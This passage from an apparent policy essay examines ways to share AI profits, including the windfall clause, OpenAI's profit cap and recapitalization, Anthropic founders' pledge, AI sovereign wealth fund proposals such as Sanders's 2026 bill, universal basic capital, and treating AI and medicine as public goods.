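- A body overseen by governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would use AI to pursue goals such as ending hunger.

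If the trust divided the 488 billion dollars equally among the roughly 10 billion people who may be alive in 2060, each would get about 49 dollars a year. That would matter a lot to someone in extreme poverty, but it would not replace anyone's wages. The expert fund could do more for the poorest, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that some health programmes achieve more per dollar than cash does. But unelected experts would choose the causes.

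For this reason, critics say governments should tax the profits and let voters decide. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes are often more legitimate, and the clause would not prevent a government from imposing one. Their main reply is that national taxes mostly benefit the taxing country's citizens, and the countries that host the richest AI companies are likely to be rich already. This is a good reason to give the money to an international body, but it doesn't justify giving donors some say in how it is spent, which O'Keefe and colleagues would allow to persuade companies to sign.

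The choice also depends on why people should get the money. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives compensation as one reason to share AI profits, since companies train their models on writing and art people have made over centuries. The equal trust fits that reasoning better than the expert fund, because compensation is owed to those people or their descendants, whatever a donor would prefer to fund.

### Why American directors could sign

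Directors must act in their company's interest, so shareholders might sue directors who promised to give away a fifth or half of its future profits. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law because more large American companies are incorporated there than in any other state. Delaware allows companies to make reasonable charitable gifts. Its courts take some guidance from federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of its taxable income. The windfall clause's top rates could exceed that limit.

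O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts should judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. For example, in 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, share options that eventually earned him $5.3 billion before tax. The company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year. The grant was reasonable at the time, though it would have been absurd pay for a company of that size if anyone had known the outcome.

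O'Keefe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a company that in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of owing 488 billion dollars every year from 2060 onwards. If the company discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, the promise costs about 649 million dollars in 2019 terms (they use 2010 prices throughout). They note that this is about 60 per cent more than the drug company Gilead gave away in 2015, when it was the largest corporate donor. The comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because the 649 million covers all the payments the company would ever make, while Gilead's figure covers one year.

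But the result depends heavily on the odds that the company will have to pay. If a company had a 20 per cent chance of owing the same yearly sum, starting in ten years, the promise would cost about 340 billion dollars. Directors are therefore safest signing when their company is least likely to have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues saw this problem and called the project time-sensitive. The problem is less serious for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders.

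Once a company has signed, the charity's legal position grows stronger with time. Shareholders would normally have three years to challenge the contract, counted from the signing rather than from the first large payment.

### Why a company might want to sign

Signing a windfall clause might help a company recruit idealistic researchers or persuade governments not to seize its profits. The second motive has a precedent. The mining company Union Minière made huge profits in the Belgian Congo from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want people to notice how large the profits were.

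A less obvious motive is that the clause might protect the company from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing model of a race between AI companies. Each company has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

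If there is a disaster, every company gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is what Bova and colleagues call "enmity". Enmity is 0 if a company is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and 1 if a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

If the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the companies' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The leader would prefer to be more careful, but then the second company could overtake it.

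Now suppose every company promises to give a share p of the prize to good causes. Losing becomes less painful, because the winner keeps less. Let d measure how bad the companies think it is for the money to go to those causes, on the same scale as enmity. The clause then lowers enmity from e to

e(1 − p) / (1 − pd),

and the winner's payoff, if there is no disaster, falls from 1 to 1 − pd. The next table uses the same race, with d at 0.2.

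| Share of the prize pledged | Safety | Winner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| About 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The winner does best by promising about 65 per cent of the prize, just enough to remove the risk of disaster, because it is then far more likely to survive to enjoy the rest. Bova and colleagues also consider companies that sign before they know who will lead. In a moderately dangerous race between two companies, they would gain from pledging the whole prize as long as d was no higher than about 0.4. This holds for a wider range of d when the race is more dangerous, for example because more companies have joined it.

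The result depends heavily on d. If a company sees no value in the good causes, d is 1, enmity stays the same in the formula, and the company gives up money without making anyone safer. Many AI researchers may care about global health, but pension funds and other outside shareholders have less reason to value a donation almost as much as a dividend. The choice of causes therefore affects whether companies will sign, and a company may insist on causes that its founders like.

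The pledges in the model are also much larger than those in the schedule. Under the schedule, a company with 5 trillion dollars of profit in 2060 would give away about 10 per cent, which in the table raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.44. So the model supports a much tougher clause than the one O'Keefe and colleagues drafted. The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, and that the winner keeps its word.

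### Whether a company would keep its word

A law student's post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, argues that under English law, breaking the promise could be cheaper than keeping it. When someone breaks a contract, an English court usually awards money for what the other side has lost. For a future loss, the court estimates how likely it was to happen, and awards nothing if the chance is only "remote speculation". If an AI company sold its most promising technology two years before the windfall, a sceptical judge might decide that trillion-dollar profits were never likely. The court would not undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith.

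The company can compare the costs in advance. If keeping the promise would cost 500 billion dollars, while breaking it would mean 10 billion in legal fees and a 30 per cent chance of having to pay the 500 billion anyway, the expected cost of breaking it is 160 billion.

The post suggests some partial remedies. The contract could have a panel of experts, chosen in advance, estimate the loss in place of a judge, although the company would try to fill the panel with people who doubt that AI will progress quickly. The charity should give something in return for the promise, since English courts will not order a company to keep a promise it received nothing for. The company could promise a special class of shares instead of money, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique than to keep up a series of payments.

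O'Keefe and colleagues are more confident about American law, where courts tend to enforce promises to charities. They also have answers to several tricks:

- If a company moves its profits to a subsidiary, the clause can count the profits of the whole group, in every country.
- If it rushes the money out to shareholders as dividends, it breaks the law, because a company has to set aside what it owes first.
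- If it sells its AI to a company that has not signed, the sale price counts as profit, so the shareholders gain nothing unless the buyer pays more than the AI is worth.

The last answer works for a sale at full price. It works less well for the early sale that worries the law student, because nobody knows yet what the technology is worth and a low price may look fair.

No list of ways to escape the clause can be complete, and a company with a windfall could afford to look for more. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher imagines a company that earns 11 trillion dollars in a year and would rationally spend up to 10 trillion on escaping the clause. If the clause had cost 10 million dollars to draft, the company could outspend its drafters a million to one. Leike found no legal battle with a ratio much above a thousand to one.

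These numbers fit Bostrom's ceiling of one trillion. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, the company would owe about 2 trillion at today's world output, so it would not spend more than that. A reader of Leike's critique also replied that extra money for lawyers soon stops helping, since the outcome depends on the evidence and the judge. That is probably true of an honest court, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a company powerful enough to bribe or threaten the court, and they admit that the clause can't solve this.

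Investors may also prefer to invest in a rival that has not signed the clause, which would hurt the most public-spirited companies. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested letting a company issue new shares whose claim on the windfall would come before the charity's. In the forum discussion *FHI Report*, a former equity analyst described how a company could abuse this. Three founders could sign the clause, issue exempt shares to investors and staff until the original shares make up 1 per cent of the company, and then buy back the original shares. O'Keefe replied that it might be better to issue shares to a trust when the company signs, since they are worth very little then.

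The company might also persuade the charity to accept a weaker contract. Bova and colleagues found that a leader that had signed early would usually still prefer the clause to none after learning how far ahead it was, but would want to pledge less. In the example above, a company that had pledged everything would rather pledge 65 per cent. A leader with a very large lead would be safe without the clause and would gain by abandoning it. Bova and colleagues did not model renegotiation, but OpenAI has provided a real case of it.

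### OpenAI's profit cap and the stake that replaced it

OpenAI, which helped fund the report by O'Keefe and colleagues, began as a nonprofit and created a "capped-profit" company in 2019. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Like a windfall clause, the cap would cost investors nothing unless the company became extraordinarily successful.

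OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits in October 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the change let the company raise money like other technology firms, and that SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured. *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization* (2025) says the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company and the right to appoint its board. The foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

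Suppose, to simplify, that investors had put in 10 billion dollars, all under a 100-fold cap, and that nobody else had a claim. The investors would have been entitled to the first trillion dollars of value, and the nonprofit to anything above that.

| Value the company creates | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
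| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus the warrant |

The foundation is better off if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse off in the extreme case the cap was meant for. Zvi Mowshowitz is scathing about the exchange in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He notes that OpenAI has not published the formula for the warrant, and he does not expect the company to honour it. However, the foundation already owns its shares, and it might never have collected anything under the cap.

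Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control but still removed the profit cap. Delaware announced that it had no objection to the revised plan.

The public has little power to enforce such arrangements. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers of a charity for misusing its money, so someone who thinks the OpenAI Foundation gives away too little cannot take it to court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a windfall fund's charter should name an outside group with the right to sue, so that enforcement would not depend on an elected official's priorities.

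### The pledge by Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, Lichtenberg reported when the company filed to go public. At the offer price, those shares are worth about 16 billion dollars per founder, or 112 billion in all, about a tenth of the company. The pledge applies whether or not Anthropic ever earns a windfall, but it doesn't cover other owners' shares or change the founders' controlling vote.

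How firmly a pledge binds a donor depends on its form. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, an unenforceable promise by billionaires to donate more than half of their wealth, with the Founders Pledge, a binding commitment by entrepreneurs to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their companies. A public promise to give to charity in general is like the Giving Pledge, while a signed promise to a particular charity is much closer to the Founders Pledge because that charity could sue.

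| Commitment | What it gives away | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A rising share of very large profits | The fund or trust that signs it | The company and the recipient together |
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025) | Returns above the investors' limit | The nonprofit, and the attorneys general who oversaw it | OpenAI and its investors, who removed it after the attorneys general had reviewed the plan |
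| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26% of the company in 2025, plus the warrant | The foundation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California | The foundation's board, under the attorneys general's supervision; new share issues can also shrink the percentage |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of each founder's shares | Nobody, except a charity with a binding agreement | Each founder, except where such an agreement exists |

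A founder can also donate the shares to a foundation they run, which fulfils the pledge without giving up much influence. They could no longer spend the money on themselves, but could still decide which diseases to study, which schools to support and which countries to help. If the pledge has no deadline, the founder can also put off these gifts for life, which would be much longer if treatments for ageing worked.

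## Public shareholdings: existing wealth funds and the proposals of 2026

A government that owned shares in AI companies wouldn't have to wait for the founders to give theirs away, and its shares would gain value as the companies grew. Several governments already run large funds that own shares in companies, and two of the best known began with oil money. In 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed doing something similar with AI.

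### What Alaska and Norway do with their oil money

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. Politicians can spend what the fund earns but not the royalties it has saved. The fund now holds more than $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 bill that takes Alaska as a model. That is about $120,000 for each of roughly 740,000 Alaskans. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly cash dividend.

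A formula originally set the dividend at about half of the fund's average earnings. When oil prices collapsed, the governor vetoed half of the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled a year later that the legislature could set any amount. Since 2018 the state has taken about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, which legislators divide between dividends and public services. Alaska has no state income tax, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and roads. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Five per cent of the fund's present value would be about $6,000 per person, so most of the money now goes to public services.

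Norway created its wealth fund in 1990. The fund now manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). The money comes from taxes on oil companies and from the state's own stakes in oil and gas fields. The government spends money from the fund through its ordinary budget rather than paying it directly to citizens. Under a rule from 2001, it should spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. The government initially estimated that return at 4 per cent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017, which now allows about $11,700 of public spending per citizen each year. The rule is a political agreement under which governments can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom.

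Both governments have kept their savings, but Alaskans have had much less success keeping their dividend. A constitutional ban on spending the savings does not stop politicians from redirecting the income.

The dividend doesn't seem to have stopped Alaskans from working. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed Alaska's before the dividend began in 1982. After that, about the same share of people had jobs in Alaska as in the mix. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher in Alaska, an increase of 17 per cent. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, while the money Alaskans spent locally created other jobs. The dividend has never been enough to live on, so this is weak evidence about payments large enough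 to replace wages.

The dividend has reduced poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey (2016), in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska*, recalculated household incomes from census surveys with and without the dividend, because the surveys recorded it badly. They found that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans, or 2 to 3 per cent of the population, above the poverty line each year. They assumed that people would have earned the same without it, which fits the employment results.

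### Why AI shares are different from oil

Alaska and Norway owned their oil before any company drilled for it, whereas private investors already own the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote the 2026 bill, argues that AI is also a public resource, because companies trained their models on work that millions of people produced. This is a reason to pay the public something, but it doesn't determine how much, because researchers, chips and electricity also contributed to the models' value. The bill would also apply to companies that make chips and robots, whose products depend much less on other people's writing.

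Oil brings in cash as soon as it sells. Norway can tax oil companies' profits at 78 per cent without driving them away, partly because it lets them deduct their investments, much as a cash-flow tax does. A young AI company, by contrast, may make its owners very rich but pay them no cash for years.

Oil money also lets a country spread its risks. Norway sells oil, which will run out, and buys small stakes in thousands of companies around the world. A fund that held only AI shares would concentrate the country's risks. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies with large AI investments already make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from just over a fifth in 2022.

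Norway had a surplus to invest, while the United States runs a deficit and would have to borrow to buy shares. The American proposals of 2026 mostly avoid this problem by having the companies hand over shares for free.

### Sanders's plan for half of each large AI company

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. Each would pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, which would halve every existing owner's percentage stake. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, for example, would fall from 26 per cent to 13 per cent.

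The government would receive half of each class of shares, regardless of the company's voting rules. At Anthropic, it would apparently gain part of the voting power now attached to the founders' special share. With exactly half the votes, it could block a proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone.

A seven-member commission would manage the shares and choose directors for each company's board. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove a member only for serious failings. Members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they chose could put these goals ahead of profit without risking a lawsuit.

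Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from everything else they do. This would be very difficult for Google, which uses AI throughout its search and advertising businesses.

Under the bill, the tax that Sanders calls one-time would apply again whenever a company issued more shares. A company that sold shares to new investors or gave them to staff would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of which belongs to the fund, and it raises $10 billion from new investors to build a data centre. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion. The fund owns $55 billion of this and the new investors own $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. They gain only if the data centre is worth more than twice its cost. If the company borrows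 the money instead, they gain if the data centre is worth more than the loan. The bill would therefore push AI companies towards debt, which makes them more likely to fail in a bad year.

The bill, S.4825, went to a Senate committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows no later step. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

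### Whether the fund could pay everyone 1,000 dollars

The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The arithmetic is right, since five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of some 343 million people.

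The source of the fund's cash is less clear. Under the bill, payments may not require the fund to sell its shares, and Roll Call reports that it could not sell them at all. Sanders told reporters the money would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. A dividend goes to private shareholders as well as to the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. The $700 billion is nearly three times what Nvidia would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate.

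Technology companies usually reinvest their profits. Cameron (2026), a blogger, points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that the promised 5 per cent payout is about ten times what technology shares typically pay in dividends. At the typical rate, each American would get about $100 a year. The commission could press companies to pay higher dividends, but they would then have less to spend on chips and research, and the fund would grow more slowly.

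If a later Congress let the fund sell 5 per cent of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent in ten years. Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares to control AI companies or to pay citizens, but can't keep doing both. This is probably true of companies still growing fast, but it isn't true of all companies. Norway has long collected dividends from the oil company Equinor while keeping a majority of its shares.

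The payments would also depend on Congress. The bill allows but does not require Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, and the money could go to health care, education or housing instead of cheques. Congress could therefore cut the dividend in a tight budget year, as Alaska's legislature has done.

The $7 trillion figure is based on share prices before the tax. Cameron expects prices to fall if the government takes half of each company with the stated aim of being able to slow it down. If they fell by 30 per cent, the payment would be about $700, even with a full 5 per cent payout. Sanders's office says the companies would bear such losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would lose no money of its own, but people who relied on the dividend would lose income.

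Even a much smaller payment would shift wealth towards the poor. The bottom half of Americans own hardly any shares, so they would lose very little to the tax, and they would receive half of any money paid out equally.

### Smaller stakes for the government

OpenAI also favours public ownership, on a smaller scale. Its April policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in growth from AI. The company describes its ideas as exploratory and has offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to develop them. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders he wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but couldn't support a 50 per cent stake.

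In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman had suggested that every leading American AI developer contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of that each year, each American would receive about $6. If Anthropic also contributed 5 per cent, valued at its later public offering price, the payment would rise to about $14.

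| Fund | Source | Size | Per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oil taxes and state stakes in oil fields | Over $2 trillion | Over $390,000 |
| Alaska | Oil royalties | Over $89 billion | About $120,000 |
| Sanders's bill | Half of each large AI company | About $7 trillion | About $20,000 |
| Reported OpenAI stake | 5% of OpenAI | About $42.6 billion | About $124 |

OpenAI probably no longer intends to do this. Altman said a week later that reports of the 5 per cent stake contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Cameron cites a later report in the Washington Sun that Altman had privately rejected the plan.

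President Donald Trump has shown interest in public stakes in AI companies but has not settled on a plan. In June he said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea a "partnership" with the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). No legal mechanism for this existed at the time (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). When TIME asked him about it again in October, he said "I might" in reply to the idea of taking such stakes.

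The Trump administration has already made deals for stakes in more than two dozen companies within a year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Takes Equity Stakes in Dozens of Firms* (2026). It got about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants that the company was already due to receive. Intel's shares have since risen a great deal, but a shareholder is suing to undo the deal, as Fortune (2026) reported. Until the courts decide, it is uncertain how secure the government's other stakes are.

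The Labour MP Liam Byrne wants the British public to get shares in exchange for something that AI companies need. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains whenever public money, data, infrastructure or other scarce assets help a private company to profit. Electricity is the clearest example, because another 315 British data centre projects have applied for grid connections and some companies face a wait until 2033. A developer might readily give up a few per cent of a data centre to open it several years earlier.

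Byrne's fund is closer to the oil funds than Sanders's plan is, because the state would be charging for something it controls. The charge would capture rent from the scarcity of grid connections, so it need not discourage much investment. But if the state sold places in the grid queue for shares, it would have a reason to put data centres ahead of housing estates and hospitals, which have no shares to offer. Byrne chairs a parliamentary committee on business but isn't a minister, and his fund is still a proposal.

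### Shares as insurance

Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments acquire shares before they know how powerful AI will become. If AI disappoints, the shares will earn modest returns, but workers will still earn wages that the state can tax. If AI replaces most workers, revenue from wage taxes will shrink just as the shares become most valuable. The table gives a small example in which the state taxes wages at 30 per cent. In the last two rows, the state has also borrowed money to buy a tenth of the country's capital.

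| | AI disappoints | AI replaces most workers |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 70 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 30 | 160 |
| Revenue from wage tax | 21 | 12 |
| Income from the state's shares | 3 | 16 |
| Interest on the borrowed money | −4 | −4 |
| Total for the state | 20 | 24 |

Without the shares, the state's income would fall from 21 to 12 if AI took over. Owning them insures the state against this loss by raising its income in that case to 24, but lowers its income in the ordinary case from 21 to 20. If share prices have already risen because investors expect AI to succeed, the state pays more for the same income and loses more if they are wrong.

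The example also assumes that the state owns some of everything. A fund that held shares only in AI developers would be poor insurance if the income went to the owners of chips, power stations or land, as some of the economic models predict. Sanders's bill covers more of the supply chain than the reported OpenAI plan, since it includes data centres, chips and robots. A fund that bought shares across the whole stock market would cover more possibilities, but would earn less if AI developers kept most of the profit.

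Wealth funds have to be in place before job losses to insure against them, but Anthropic's proposal leaves them until late. The Decoder reports that the company ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it would support capital accounts for every child from birth, wage insurance and training subsidies. At about 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment benefits. It would consider AI wealth funds, basic income or higher taxes on capital gains only if unemployment exceeded its historic highs. By then, AI shares would probably cost far more than they do today. Korinek and Lockwood include wealth funds among the preparations to make before workers lose their jobs.

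Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a June essay that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many people would probably need long-term income support. He wrote that taxes on AI companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for it, and mentioned universal capital accounts as another possibility. These are recommendations to governments, and none commits Anthropic to hand over shares.

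### Giving each person capital they can't sell

Under universal basic capital, each citizen would have their own holding instead of relying on the government to share out a fund's income. The United States has a very small version. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money stays in funds that track the American stock market until the child is 18. If it grew by 5 per cent a year after inflation, it would then be worth about $2,400. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes opening such accounts to more people and allowing a wider range of investments.

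Growiec and colleagues describe a larger scheme in which big companies would transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution could depend on its sales within the country, so moving its headquarters abroad would not reduce what it owed.

They argue that people must not be able to sell these holdings or acquire more than one. Otherwise, the effect on inequality would disappear, because people who needed rent money would sell to people with savings, and after a few years the rich would own most of the shares again. Something like this happened in Russia, where the government gave every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and company managers and a few investors ended up with much of the country's industry.

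A ban on selling also has a drawback. A woman who needed $20,000 for an operation might own shares worth more than that and be unable to use them. The ban also makes universal basic capital closely resemble a basic income that rises and falls with profits. Growiec and colleagues still see a difference, because owners would have less to gain from resisting universal basic capital. If a tax on capital paid for a basic income, owners could hide their wealth from the tax and lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than profits. With universal basic capital, citizens' income would rise automatically as companies grew.

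Growiec and colleagues also mention a 1994 plan by the economist John Roemer. Every adult would get an equal number of coupons to exchange for shares of their choice, but nobody could exchange coupons or shares for money. Each person's holding would return to the state at death. If treatments for ageing greatly reduced the number of deaths, few holdings would return, and the shares for each new generation would have to come from everyone else's holdings.

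The size of a public shareholding matters more than its legal form. If the public took a fraction of all capital from its owners in proportion to their holdings, and divided it equally, the Gini coefficient for income from capital would fall by that same fraction. To bring Trammell and Patel's Gini of 0.95 for a fully automated economy down to today's American figure of 0.42, the public would need about 56 per cent of all capital. A half share of the AI companies alone would not be enough unless those companies had come to own nearly everything, and a 5 per cent share would hardly change the Gini.

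### Owners, regulators and investors

A government that owns shares in a company has a financial reason not to restrict it. The United States already imposes such restrictions. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to disable two models temporarily and pressed OpenAI to delay the general release of another. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in such decisions. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4 billion, which would not matter much in the federal budget. If wider restrictions cut the whole industry's value by a tenth, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion.

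The conflict can also hurt people who want access to AI. A government that depended on AI profits might tolerate high prices, or protect the companies it owned from cheaper rivals. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies are offering shares partly as protection against regulation and competition. Sanders's bill tries to prevent some of this by requiring the commission to promote competition and publish its votes, forbidding it to coordinate rival companies, and banning the use of the fund for bailouts. But the political leaders who draw up the lists of commissioners would also spend the dividends.

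American Action Forum, a right-leaning think tank, worries instead that government directors would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Sanders regards the power to slow AI down as an advantage, so the two disagree largely about how dangerous AI is. Whichever is right, shares outlast the government that acquires them, and a later government may use them for different ends. In October, Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives were already considering what they could do with such stakes.

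Norway avoids most of this conflict because its fund invests only abroad, in companies Norway doesn't regulate, and is limited to 10 per cent of the votes in any company, too few to run it. But a state can still come to depend on small stakes. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's rules on ethical exclusions after the government warned that they might force the fund to sell shares in some of the largest American technology companies.

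Taking shares without payment may also deter investment. Korinek and Lockwood explain that an unexpected tax on existing capital does less economic harm than a continuing tax on the normal return, since nobody can undo an investment already made. But a government that does this once can do it again, and investors who expect another levy will invest less. Korinek and Lockwood therefore consider one-off levies impractical and prefer using ordinary tax revenue to buy shares. Owners would probably also argue in court that Sanders's bill takes their property without the compensation the Constitution requires.

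Donated shares avoid this problem in principle. But a gift is less clearly voluntary when the recipient is also deciding whether the company may release its next product.

A fund of AI shares is also risky because its companies would tend to fail together. The insurance argument partly addresses this, since people are more likely to keep their jobs if AI disappoints, but it doesn't cover a financial crash. If AI shares fell sharply and caused a recession, people would lose wages and dividends in the same year, and AI might still replace workers later.

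None of the American plans would pay people abroad. This is hard to defend under the bill's own reasoning that AI is the product of "humanity's collective intelligence." If the fund divided $350 billion a year among everyone in the world, each person would get about $42. That is too little to replace a wage anywhere, but it would matter to someone living on $3 a day. The bill would also take half of foreigners' stakes in American AI companies, including those held by Norway's fund.

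Other countries can buy shares in AI companies on the stock market, including Anthropic's since November. Norway's fund already owns part of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Norwegians will get some of the income from American AI whatever Congress decides. Countries with debts instead of savings would have to borrow to buy shares, and the poorest countries pay the highest interest rates.

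## Public provision: treating AI and life-extending medicine as public goods

A dividend from AI shares would give people money, but it wouldn't require the owners of AI models or treatments for ageing to sell to them, or to charge a price they could afford. Under public provision, the state would supply or pay for the models and treatments directly. Supporters often call AI and medicine "public goods", and many mean only that everyone should have them. Economists' narrower definition helps to show which parts of AI and medicine a state could give to everyone for a single payment, and which it would have to keep paying for.

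### What people can share without using it up

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from using, such as street lighting. A company can copy a trained AI model as often as it likes without making the original worse, but it can also keep the model on its own computers and turn people away. Running the model also takes time on a chip, so each answer uses capacity that someone else might have wanted.

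Medicine has a similar split. Only one patient can take a given pill, but any number of factories can follow the formula for making it. A patent lets its owner stop them for a time.

| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can an owner shut people out? |
|---|---|---|
| Model on a company's own computers | No | Yes |
| Model that anyone can download | No | No |
| Time on a chip | Yes | Yes |
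| Patented formula | No | Yes, until the patent expires |
| Formula without a patent | No | No |
| Doses and clinic time | Yes | Yes |

Excluding people from a good is wasteful when serving them would cost almost nothing. Suppose a model costs 1 billion dollars to train and almost nothing to run, and 100 million people value it at between 0 and 40 dollars each, spread evenly across that range. A company with no rivals would earn the most by charging 20 dollars. Half the people would buy it, and the 1 billion dollars in revenue would just cover the training. The other 50 million would have gained an average of 10 dollars each from using it, so the price wastes 500 million dollars of benefit. If the state paid for the training and published the model, no one would be priced out.

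The result changes if running the model costs 10 dollars per user. A quarter of the people value it at less than that, at an average of 5 dollars. Serving them for free costs 250 million dollars and gives them 125 million dollars in benefit. On this reasoning, the state should publish the model but charge people what it costs to run.

But the calculation measures benefit by what people would pay. A poor woman may offer only 5 dollars for something she badly needs because she has only 5 dollars. The political claim that everyone should have access is partly a response to this problem. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases such a claim on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The same words would support a right to life-extending medicine. Such a right is a reason for the state to pay for chips and doses, though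 it doesn't make them less scarce. States already pay for schools, where places are also limited.

### Public computing centres

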